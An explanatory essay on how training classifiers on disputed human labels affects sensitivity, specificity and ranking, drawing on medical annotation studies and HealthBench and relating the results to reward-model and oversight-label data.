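# Training classifiers on disputed human labels: effects on sensitivity and specificity, and what carries over to reward models and oversight

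## Sensitivity, specificity and how a disputed label arises

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups, such as scans with and without a tumour, or online posts that do and do not break a rule. Developers build most classifiers by collecting cases, asking annotators (people qualified to judge the cases) to mark each one positive or negative, and adjusting the program until its output matches those labels. Annotators often disagree. A *disputed case* is one that annotators labelled differently, and a *consensus case* is one that they all labelled the same way. In HateXplain, a collection of online posts that annotators sorted into hateful, offensive and normal, they disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), so a developer who dropped every disputed post would lose nearly half the data.

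One claim is that a classifier trained only on disputed cases would still catch most true positives but would raise more false alarms. In diagnostic testing terms, it would keep its sensitivity and lose specificity. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where several experts often read the same image or recording, but the question also arises in AI development, for both reward models and oversight labels. Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score an AI system's responses, then use the scores to train the system further. The reward model's data usually consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt and a record of which one annotators preferred. An oversight label is a human judgement of whether an AI system's output or action was harmful, false or otherwise unacceptable. Developers use these labels to train or test a monitor or judge, a second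 system that checks the first.

### The confusion matrix

Most classifiers output a score rather than a yes or no. The developer then picks a *decision threshold*, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real example, a model named ADNEX that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, with a threshold of 10%. The four possible outcomes make up the confusion matrix:

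| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

*Sensitivity* (or recall) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, here 414 of 434, or 95.4%. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64.3%; the remaining 35.7% is the false alarm rate. Both are calculated within a true class, whereas *precision* is calculated within the flagged cases. It is the share of them that are truly positive, here 414 of 578, or 71.6%. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are truly positive, 48.5% in this group.

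Surgeons who use a 10% threshold have chosen to accept a seemingly poor specificity of 64.3%. The threshold implies that they would tolerate up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one needed to treat a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be set by medical judgements of this kind, not by a search for the value that maximises some statistic.

### A moved threshold and a damaged ranking

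Lowering the threshold makes any classifier more sensitive and less specific. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ADNEX reached 0.91.

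The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the threshold is well placed. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but the model would flag nobody at a threshold of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would restore the original classifications. When Van Calster and colleagues refitted the model's probabilities to the new patients, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose and specificity fell, although the ranking of the patients did not change.

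Damage to the ranking is a different fault from a shifted threshold. If many negative cases now score as high as the positive ones, every threshold either misses positives or lets those negatives through. When the scores of positive and negative cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an AUC of 0.98. Lowering its threshold until specificity falls to 70% raises sensitivity to 99%. A classifier with 70% specificity but still only 90% sensitivity has an AUC of 0.90, so its ranking is worse. Read literally, the claim about disputed cases implies worse ranking, because specificity falls with no gain in sensitivity. If sensitivity also rose, a shifted threshold might be the whole explanation.

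The two faults are easy to confuse in practice. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, built a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina graded on five levels. The classifier's grade differed from the experts' final grade by two or more levels on 56 images, and was too severe on 53 of them. Someone with only these counts could have blamed the training labels. Krause and colleagues attribute the imbalance to their choice of a very sensitive setting for the classifier, and the classifier's AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease is consistent with that explanation.

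### False alarms when positives are rare

How much a loss of specificity matters depends on prevalence. If 1% of 100,000 cases are positive, a classifier with 90% sensitivity catches 900 of the 1,000 positives, whatever its specificity. Its specificity determines how many of the 99,000 negatives it wrongly flags.

| | 95% specificity | 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 29,700 |
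| Precision | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 5.5 | 33 |

If positives and negatives were equally common, the same fall in specificity would lower precision from 94.7% to 75%, which many users could accept. A classifier can therefore seem acceptable on a balanced test set and be useless in deployment.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. It is just under 95% in the first column of the table, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), which matches passages of online platforms' terms and conditions to regulatory categories, reports an accuracy of 0.940, with precision of 0.298 and recall of 0.425. Only 3.8% of the possible matches were positive, so a program that assigned no categories would have had an accuracy of 0.962.

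Researchers disagree about whether the AUC misleads in the same way. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) simulated detectors of seizures in newborns. They held sensitivity and specificity at 90% and made seizures rarer until there was 50 times as much non-seizure recording as seizure recording. False alarms rose from fewer than one per true alarm to more than five, while the AUC stayed at 0.9. They conclude that the AUC overstates a detector's performance when seizures are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because the AUC measures ranking and nobody should expect it to measure workload. That seems right, so a test of the claim about disputed cases needs both the AUC, to detect damage to the ranking, and the false alarm count at a realistic prevalence, to show the practical effect of that damage.

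### From three votes to one label

All these measures require one label per case. The *label rule* is the procedure for producing that label when annotators disagree.

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) analyses a dataset of gallbladder-removal videos, each showing the last 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip. For each video, three experts from a pool of twenty judge whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to clip safely. Suppose one expert accepts the view and two reject it. The video is negative under the majority rule, positive under a rule that counts any positive vote, and negative under unanimity, which requires all three votes for a positive label. (Some developers use "unanimous" for a stricter practice, described by Kljajic and colleagues, of keeping only the cases on which everyone agrees.) Adjudication sends the video to a further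 expert, or back to the panel for discussion, and can produce either label.

Developers can also train on the average of the votes instead of choosing 0 or 1. This average is called a *soft label*, and for this video it is one third. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) define the majority label as 1 when the average exceeds 0.5 and 0 when it falls below, with an adjudicator or a coin toss to settle ties. They also point out the weakness of majority rule, which is that it treats every annotator as equally good, so two novices who make the same mistake outvote the one expert.

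Over a whole dataset the rule changes the prevalence. Of the 700 training videos that Xiang and colleagues used, 360 got no vote for a sufficient view, 146 got one, 90 got two and 104 got three. Applying the rules to those counts gives:

| Label rule | Positive videos | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive vote | 340 | 48.6% |
| Majority | 194 | 27.7% |
| Unanimity | 104 | 14.9% |

The dataset's official count is 205, which matches none of these. A view must meet three anatomical criteria to be sufficient, and the organisers took the majority vote on each criterion separately. If the first expert marks all three criteria, the second marks only the first two, and the third marks only the last, then every criterion has two votes out of three. The video is therefore labelled positive, although only one expert thought the view sufficient. Eleven videos became positive in this way.

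Adjudication also changes labels. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 images independently and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. The consensus grades identified 210 images as showing moderate or worse disease. The majority vote of the specialists' first grades had caught 88.1% of these and missed 25. Discussion also removed 10 images that the majority had put in that group. Discussion is slow, and Kljajic and colleagues warn that a few members of a panel can sway it. Using a single additional expert avoids that problem but makes the labels depend heavily on one person's judgment. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two annotators and a classifier failed to agree on 15 items. An adjudicator who had not seen their labels agreed with the second annotator on 11 of them and with the first on 6. Keeping the first annotator's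 labels would therefore have changed 9 of the 15 final labels.

A case's label depends partly on which annotators happen to be chosen, whatever rule is then used to combine their votes. The case's *vote share*, *q*, is the proportion of the whole pool who would judge it positive. Suppose that 6 of the 20 surgical experts would accept a certain video, so *q* = 0.3, and that the organisers draw three of the 20 at random. The chance that all three reject the video is 32%. The chance of one acceptance is 48%, of two 18%, and of three 2%. The same video is therefore disputed about two times in three and a consensus case otherwise, and the majority rule labels it positive about one time in five. Xiang and colleagues use this model of random panels in their analysis, but note that the dataset's documentation does not describe the allocation of experts as random.

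Experts can disagree on a large share of a dataset's positives even when they agree on most of the dataset. Kljajic and colleagues report that three experts agreed on 91.5% of the samples in recordings from 79 newborns in Helsinki. At least one expert saw a seizure in only 18.4% of all samples, and the experts disagreed on nearly half of those.

Some evidence also suggests that false alarms are more common on disputed cases, even when a classifier has trained on the full range of cases. Xiang and colleagues set their classifier's threshold so that it should wrongly confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. On new videos, it wrongly confirmed 8 (21%) of the 39 insufficient ones that one of three experts had accepted. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show what happens when a classifier trains only on disputed cases.

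### Agreement coefficients

Studies of disputed labels usually summarise the disagreement in one number. Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two annotators match, is a poor choice when positives are rare, because two people who nearly always answer "negative" will match nearly always. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

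Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator answers "positive". The pilot by Svantesson, Eklund and Thordstein, in *Interrater agreement of annotations of epileptiform discharges*, gives the counts needed to calculate kappa. Two specialists marked abnormal discharges in a 78-minute electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, which the researchers analysed as 19,408 short windows. Both specialists marked 886 windows and neither marked 17,155, so raw agreement was 93%. The first marked 8.8% of all windows and the second 7.4%. Two people who marked windows at random at those rates would agree 85.1% of the time, almost always on negatives. Kappa is therefore (0.930 − 0.851) / (1 − 0.851), or 0.53. It is low despite the high raw agreement because chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

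*Gwet's AC1* has the same form but a different chance term, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of positive answers. This term is at most one half and shrinks as positive answers get rarer. Here it is 0.149, and AC1 is 0.92.

On the verbal scale commonly used for kappa, 0.53 is "moderate" and 0.92 is "almost perfect". Svantesson and colleagues reject "almost perfect" as a description of their own data, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* likewise warns against applying kappa's scale to AC1. Researchers disagree about which coefficient to prefer. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 once one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases. But in simulations by Kljajic and colleagues, a test based on AC1 got worse at telling good annotators from bad ones when negatives outnumbered positives 25 to 1, and the version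 based on kappa held up better. For training on disputed cases, the counts are more informative than either coefficient. In the EEG pilot, 1,367 windows were marked by exactly one specialist, so disputed positives outnumbered agreed ones by about three to two.

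## When disagreement is information and when it is error

The number of disputed cases in a dataset does not show why the experts disagreed. In the EEG pilot, a specialist who left a window unmarked may have overlooked a discharge, or may have examined the window and judged it normal. A developer loses nothing by correcting an oversight, but overruling a considered judgement may discard information that the classifier's users need.

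### Five sources of disagreement

A *slip* is a failure to carry out the task as set, which the annotator would correct if someone pointed it out. Some slips are hard to recognise because the answer is true. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked medical experts and crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence credited a physician with first identifying the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts answered that haemophilia causes the joint disease because they knew that it does, although the sentence did not express that relation. The crowd workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

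Annotators may also lack a fact that would settle the case. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists assign a sleep stage to each of 1,920 half-minute stretches of recording. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the stretches and discussed 30 of those. For three of the 30, they explained that their score depended on how many times they had gone through the recording, because some patterns specific to a patient become clear only near the end. A technologist on a first pass could therefore disagree with a colleague on a second, even if both judged sensibly from what they knew.

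Annotators can also disagree when they have all the facts, because the item itself is *ambiguous*. Another of Aroyo and Welty's sentences reports that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used the insecticide DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader who asks why the shortage mattered will infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while a more literal reader will find no clear relation between the drugs and the disease.

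Experts can also have different thresholds for the same label. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). One consultant gave six patients an E, and another gave only one. These two may have agreed about who was sicker but differed over how sick a patient must be to get an E, although these totals alone can't confirm that.

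Finally, annotators may hold different *values* or belong to different schools of practice. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, imagine a classifier that separates religious opinion from factual statements. One of their test sentences describes the misery in some men's eyes and ends with "Bless them!" They expect annotators to disagree about whether this is religious speech depending on their geography and background, though they did not measure this. Values also change over time. Aroyo and Welty suggest that annotators would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

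Differences in threshold and differences in values can produce the same votes, but two annotators who differ only in threshold would rank the cases in the same order and cut the ranking at different points. Annotators with different values would rank the cases differently, so no change of cut-off would make them agree.

Disputes often have several sources. The sleep technologists most often blamed their disagreements on ambiguous stretches that contained more than one sleep stage, and on differences in how their screens scaled the signal, which meant they were not looking at quite the same picture.

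### The argument that disagreement is signal

Aroyo and Welty concluded from their experiments that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their review of research from seven conferences, calling the pursuit of a single correct label a "consensus trap". The argument assumes that the disagreement recurs when other people label the same case, that it is predictable from the case, and that discarding it loses something the user needs.

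The best evidence of recurrence comes from *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019). Fifty crowd workers read each pair of sentences and rated on a sliding scale how likely the second was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted two models to the rest, and checked which model better predicted those ten. The first model was a single bell curve, as they would expect if everyone were estimating the same true value with some error. The second could use several bell curves, one for each cluster of opinion.

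Where the two models differed, the one with several curves usually did better than the one with a single curve. In 20% of the pairs, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" is necessarily forceful. But a single curve was enough for most pairs, so the study supports the premise for a minority of cases.

When the same two clusters of labels recur with new raters, both aren't necessarily right, because new raters can repeat the same mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes crowd workers who disagreed about inferences that typically had only one correct label, because they had difficulty imagining a different scenario. If a steady 30% of people make such a mistake, they will form a second cluster in every sample.

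Agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a sentence is unambiguous, either. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), annotators sometimes settle on the same reading of a sentence that has several.

The second premise, predictability, has some intuitive support. Random inattention should affect all cases about equally, but disagreement is concentrated in particular ones. Aroyo and Welty's annotators disagreed about the sentence on DDT but agreed completely about one that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that such patterns recur often enough for researchers to sort ambiguities into types, and that doing so would be more useful than only recording the vote counts.

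But errors from a shared bias also depend on the case. Experts are likely to make the haemophilia error wherever a sentence mentions two conditions they know to be linked. Someone could train a model to predict where experts will make this error and crowd workers will not, but the experts would still be wrong. Predictable disagreement is evidence against random slips, but it could still be either a reasonable difference of opinion or a mistake that many people make for the same reason.

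Cheplygina and Pluim (2018), in *Crowd disagreement about medical images is informative*, tested whether discarding disagreement loses information useful for diagnosis. Six students rated 96 images of skin lesions on five visual features, such as asymmetry and the number of colours. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify melanomas from the ratings alone. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.99 using the average ratings and 0.71 using only the standard deviations, which measure how widely the students' ratings varied.

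Disagreement alone was therefore better than chance, but the study does not show that it added anything to the average. The two are also linked, because students whose ratings average 2 on a scale from 0 to 2 cannot disagree, so a low spread partly reflects an extreme average. The students seemed to agree more often on melanomas, perhaps because those lesions looked plainly abnormal. The results varied widely between subsets of the images, and the students had access to the true diagnoses while they rated.

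This comparison does not apply to yes-or-no labels, because the average of the votes determines how much the annotators disagreed. The developer loses this information only by rounding the average to 0 or 1. The fact that averages performed well in the skin lesion study is therefore not evidence against soft labels.

For some tasks, forcing annotators to agree makes the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television shows by level of violence and focused on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators had to make choices they did not necessarily believe in.

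Other users need the right answer and have little use for a record of the split. A doctor treating a sleep disorder, for example, wants to know the patient's sleep stage. When the three technologists met in Schaekermann and colleagues' study, they reached a unanimous decision on all 30 disputed stretches, although they were free to declare a case irresolvable. Their decisions often differed from the earlier majority vote (κ = 0.54), and one technologist's original scores matched them no better than chance (κ = 0.02). For these cases, the original votes seem to have been a poor guide to what the experts would conclude after more thought. A unanimous decision can still hide ambiguity. Schaekermann and colleagues suspect that some cases were difficult partly because the technologists had to assign a gradual transition between two stages to one or the other.

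### Relabelling, prediction and learnability

Much of this dispute can be turned into tests, because the five sources lead to different expectations.

| Source | Same expert labels the case again | Split predictable from the case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Label often changes | Only if the case invites the slip | Pointing it out |
| Missing information | Label stays until the fact arrives | If the gap is visible | The missing fact |
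| Ambiguity | Label may change | Yes | A convention |
| Personal threshold | Label stays, except near the threshold | Yes, for borderline cases | An agreed threshold |
| Values or school | Label stays | Yes, especially if the annotators are known | A decision about whose view counts |

The simplest test is to give the same experts the same cases again, after they have had time to forget them. Suppose 30% of the experts label a case positive. It may be that those experts would always call it positive and the rest never would, or every expert could have a 30% chance of calling it positive on any occasion. A single round of votes can't distinguish these possibilities, but in a second round the experts would repeat their labels in the first case and often change them in the second.

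If expert *i* calls a case positive with probability *pᵢ*, two independent readings by that expert differ with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Readings by experts *i* and *j* differ with probability *pᵢ*(1 − *pⱼ*) + *pⱼ*(1 − *pᵢ*). This exceeds the average of their self-disagreement rates by (*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*)², so the gap measures lasting differences between experts.

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites research on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. If those rates are comparable, four fifths of the disagreement between colleagues would have occurred even if every radiologist had the same habits. That disagreement isn't necessarily all error, because an expert can give different answers to an ambiguous case on different days without making a slip either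 time. Having experts label the same cases again can identify their stable thresholds and values, but separating slips from ambiguity requires a further check, such as asking the experts to explain their answers.

Raghu and colleagues themselves tested whether a model can predict the split. They used retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy. On more than 20% of the images, some doctors' grades meant that the patient needed a specialist and others' meant that the patient did not. The researchers gave each image a disagreement score:

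disagreement = 1 − Σ *pₖ*²

Here *pₖ* is the share of the image's grades at level *k*, and the score is the probability that two grades drawn at random (with replacement) differ. Grades of 1, 1 and 3, for example, give 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44. The researchers divided the images into high-score and low-score groups and trained a model to predict an image's group from the photograph alone. It reached an AUC of 0.78 on new patients, so the disagreement depended partly on the images themselves.

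An ordinary classifier's uncertainty predicted disagreement slightly less well than a model trained directly on disagreement. When Raghu and colleagues first predicted the grades and then calculated disagreement from the predicted probabilities, the best AUC was 0.77. They use a simple example to show how the two methods can differ. Cases of two diagnoses centre on −1 and +1 along some scale, and a model receives only each case's distance from zero. Doctors know which side of zero a case is on, so they find a case at distance 3 easy. The classifier lacks that information, so it gives each diagnosis a probability of 50%, as though the doctors were evenly split. A model trained directly on disagreement can learn that doctors agree on distant cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a related mismatch in language, where a trained model's probabilities poorly approximated how their raters divided.

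Raghu and colleagues also had a smaller set of images for which doctors had discussed their grades and agreed on a final one. The model's disagreement score predicted, with an AUC of 0.81, whether the majority of individual grades would differ from that final grade. If the final grade is taken as correct, the majority was more likely to be wrong on images with higher predicted disagreement. Predictable disagreement can therefore include errors that experts would correct. In one example, the individual grades were widely spread, but after discussion the doctors agreed that the image showed no disease.

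A third test is whether a model can learn each expert's labels separately. An expert who applies a stable rule should be easier to imitate than one who answers erratically. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model per consultant on the 60 graded records, each described by six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The models reproduced between 50% and 77% of their own consultants' labels.

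The researchers then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care dataset. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. These figures measure agreement between the models, so they reflect disagreement between the clinicians only indirectly. Each model had only 60 training records, so the models would probably have differed somewhat even if the clinicians had all used the same rules.

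The two consultants who used grade E so differently provide better evidence of stable rules. Their labels were among the easiest to learn, and the models trained on them reproduced their habits on the new patients. The first consultant's model gave an E to 11.2% of the records, close to the consultant's own rate of 10.0%. The second consultant's model gave an E to 1.5%, close to the consultant's 1.7%. The kappa between the two models was only 0.27. Random slips would not produce such a consistent difference. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect valid and clinically useful differences in judgement.

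Consistent labels can still be wrong, because an expert can reliably apply a bad rule. The researchers compared each model's predictions with whether the patient was discharged alive or died within the hour. Models that reproduced their consultant's labels well tended to predict these outcomes somewhat better (correlation 0.51). But when the researchers used five hours of readings and more lenient cut-offs, the correlation reversed to −0.51.

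A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose labels were most learnable scored 0.438, against 0.254 for a model trained on the majority vote of all 11. Part of that difference may come from the scoring. Only A counted as a correct prediction of discharge and only E as a correct prediction of death, so any model that favoured the middle grades scored badly, even if those grades were sensible.

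### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest attempt to trace expert disagreement to its sources. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating AI systems' answers to medical questions. Physicians read a conversation and a response, then mark whether the response meets a given criterion. The study covers 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

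Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the labels into a part due to the physician, a part due to the criterion, and a remainder:

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few were consistently lenient or strict. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. General differences in threshold therefore explain little of the disagreement here, in contrast to what the intensive-care grades suggest. Physicians could still be strict about some criteria and lenient about others. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for that, this variation accounted for about half of the criterion's share and left the remainder unchanged.

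The remaining 81.8% includes differences between cases as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. If one response meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference ends up in the remainder even when every physician agrees about both. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remainder as noise, by which they mean variation in how physicians respond to particular cases and variation within one physician from day to day. But because it also contains differences between cases, 81.8% is not the share of disagreement that is noise or that nobody can explain.

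Disagreement about the same case makes up roughly 60% of the total variance, including a small part that arises because some physicians grade more leniently than others. This is a rough estimate. Almost all cases had two graders, so the variance within a case averages half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Around 0.04 of the residual variance of 0.148 is probably variation between cases on which physicians would agree.

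Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed which cases had split votes. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether votes split, and models that tried to predict splits from the text did poorly. One that used simple features such as length reached an AUC of 0.58, and one that used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) reached 0.485, slightly worse than chance. Disagreement about retinal photographs was far more predictable. The HealthBench splits may be mostly random, or general-purpose embeddings may miss the details that divided the physicians.

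The clearest result concerns missing information. A separate group of physicians had already labelled the type of uncertainty in the user's question for 8,526 cases. Some questions had reducible uncertainty, the dataset's term for uncertainty caused by missing context or ambiguous phrasing. Others had only irreducible uncertainty, meaning that medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
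|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Of the cases with reducible uncertainty, meaning missing context or ambiguous phrasing, 28% were disputed, compared with 13.2% of cases with none. The odds of a dispute (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were therefore 0.39 and 0.15, a ratio of about 2.55. Real medical uncertainty was not associated with much more disagreement.

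This is good evidence that some disagreement contains information about the question. A developer who finds that physicians split on a case has some reason to check whether the user left something out. It doesn't show that supplying the missing fact would end the dispute, because nobody randomly added or removed context. Incomplete questions may differ in other ways, such as requiring physicians to judge whether the AI system should have asked for more details. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did vary the context, and the variance of their raters' scores rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They warn that longer texts also demand more effort, but the result suggests that extra context can give people more to disagree about. In HealthBench, the type of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes had some other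 cause.

The odds ratio of 1.01 does not show that experts agree about ambiguous cases in general, because the physicians were judging an AI system's response. They could agree that the response handled an unsettled medical question properly without agreeing on the answer. Criteria about whether a response hedged appropriately had the lowest disagreement rate of any group, at 19.2%. Medical uncertainty might well have divided the physicians if they had been asked to choose a diagnosis or a treatment.

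These data also cannot show how much of the disagreement was error, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas consider having physicians regrade the same cases the highest priority for future work. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reexamined cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench physicians are similarly inconsistent, a large part of their disagreement could be random.

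With only two graders per case, the recorded votes also can't show whether disagreement is spread evenly across cases or concentrated in some of them. A dispute rate of 22.5% would arise if, on every case, any physician had a 13% chance of giving the minority answer. The same rate would arise if 45% of cases divided physicians evenly and the rest were unanimous. In the first situation, the disputed cases would be a random sample of all cases, and a second pair of physicians would agree on most of them. In the second, the disputed cases would be a distinct group, and half of them would split the next pair as well. A developer who trained a classifier only on the disputed cases would therefore be using very different data in the two situations.

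## What a classifier can learn from disputed cases alone

The vote share *q* makes it possible to calculate what a classifier can learn from disputed cases. The calculation assumes that experts vote independently, each calling a given case positive with probability *q*, and that a case is truly positive if most of the pool would call it positive (*q* above 0.5). The pool may be wrong about some cases, but this definition separates the effect of selecting disputed cases from the question of whether experts are right. An ideal classifier, with unlimited data and every feature (measured property of a case) that affects *q*, would flag exactly the cases with *q* above 0.5. If it still flags exactly those cases after the developer has discarded every consensus case from the training data, the selection alone does not cause false alarms.

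### Two experts

If two experts each independently vote positive on a case with probability *q*, they disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If the developer keeps both votes, every disputed case has one positive and one negative vote, so its soft label is 0.5. A case with *q* = 0.9 enters the training set less often than a case with *q* = 0.5, but it gets the same label. No training method can learn to separate positives from negatives when all the labels are the same. If the developer instead settles each tie with a coin toss, the labels vary but are unrelated to the case.

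Knowing who cast which vote could help if the experts differ in skill. Raykar and colleagues estimate each expert's sensitivity and specificity and give more weight to the better experts. Suppose expert A is right about 90% of positives and 90% of negatives, and expert B about 70% of each. When A votes positive and B negative, those votes are (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 3.9 times as likely for a true positive as for a true negative. But the developer cannot tell from the disputed cases alone that A is the better expert. B's votes on those cases are always the opposite of A's, so a classifier that imitated A would fit the data just as well as one that imitated B and reversed every answer.

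Adding a third expert from the same pool solves the problem. That expert votes positive with probability *q*, so the tie-breaking label depends on the case.

### Three experts and a majority label

Three experts split two to one in favour of a positive label with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*), and two to one against with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*)². The chance of any dispute is the sum, 3*q*(1 − *q*). The chance that a disputed case gets a positive majority label is therefore

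3*q*²(1 − *q*) / [3*q*²(1 − *q*) + 3*q*(1 − *q*)²] = *q*

The ideal classifier trained only on disputed cases thus learns *q*, and its boundary stays at *q* = 0.5. The same is true for larger panels that split by a single vote, such as three to two. If the classifier had trained on all the cases, it would have learned the chance of a positive majority in the whole panel, 3*q*² − 2*q*³. This gives different scores (0.78 instead of 0.70 for a case with *q* = 0.7), but it also equals 0.5 when *q* = 0.5, so the two classifiers flag the same cases.

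There is even some reason to prefer disputed cases. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (2016) assumes that cases annotators agree on lie far from the boundary between the classes and that disputed cases lie near it. If that is right, the disputed cases are the ones that show where the boundary is.

A made-up collection of 1,000 scans, each read by three experts, shows what the selection does to the data:

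| | Clear negatives | Borderline | Clear positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share *q* | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 | |
| Scans | 850 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a dispute | 5.9% | 75% | 5.9% | |
| Expected disputed scans | 50 | 75 | 3 | 128 |
| Positive majority labels, all scans | 1 | 50 | 50 | 101 |
| Positive majority labels, disputed scans | 1 | 37.5 | 3 | 41 |

Selecting only disputed cases raises the share of positive labels from 10% to 32% because it removes 94% of the clear negatives. This should not cause more false alarms on clear negatives, because each one that remains still has only a 2% chance of a positive label. The ideal classifier would still give it a score of 0.02.

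The developer has only 128 scans, which is far from the ideal. The labels for 75 of them are in effect coin tosses, and a classifier that fits those labels will make mistakes. The noise doesn't favour either class, though, so it should worsen the ranking and lower both sensitivity and specificity.

### Other label rules

The cancellation depends on the majority rule. If the developer counts any positive vote as a positive label, every disputed case is positive, so the classifier learns to flag everything, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. If the developer requires unanimity, every disputed case is negative and the classifier learns to flag nothing. Both rules do less damage when the developer trains on all the cases. An ideal classifier would then put its boundary at *q* = 0.21 under the any-positive rule and at *q* = 0.79 under unanimity.

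Training on soft labels from disputed cases alone compresses the classifier's scores into the range from 0.33 to 0.67. When three experts read each case, a disputed case has a soft label of either one third or two thirds, so the average label for cases with vote share *q* is (1 + *q*)/3. A case with a vote share of 0.5 still scores 0.5, but a clear negative scores 0.34 instead of 0.02. A hospital that flags every scan scoring above 10%, as the surgeons in the ovarian tumour example did, would flag all 1,000 scans. The classifier still ranks cases in the same order, so raising the threshold to (1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37, would restore the intended decisions.

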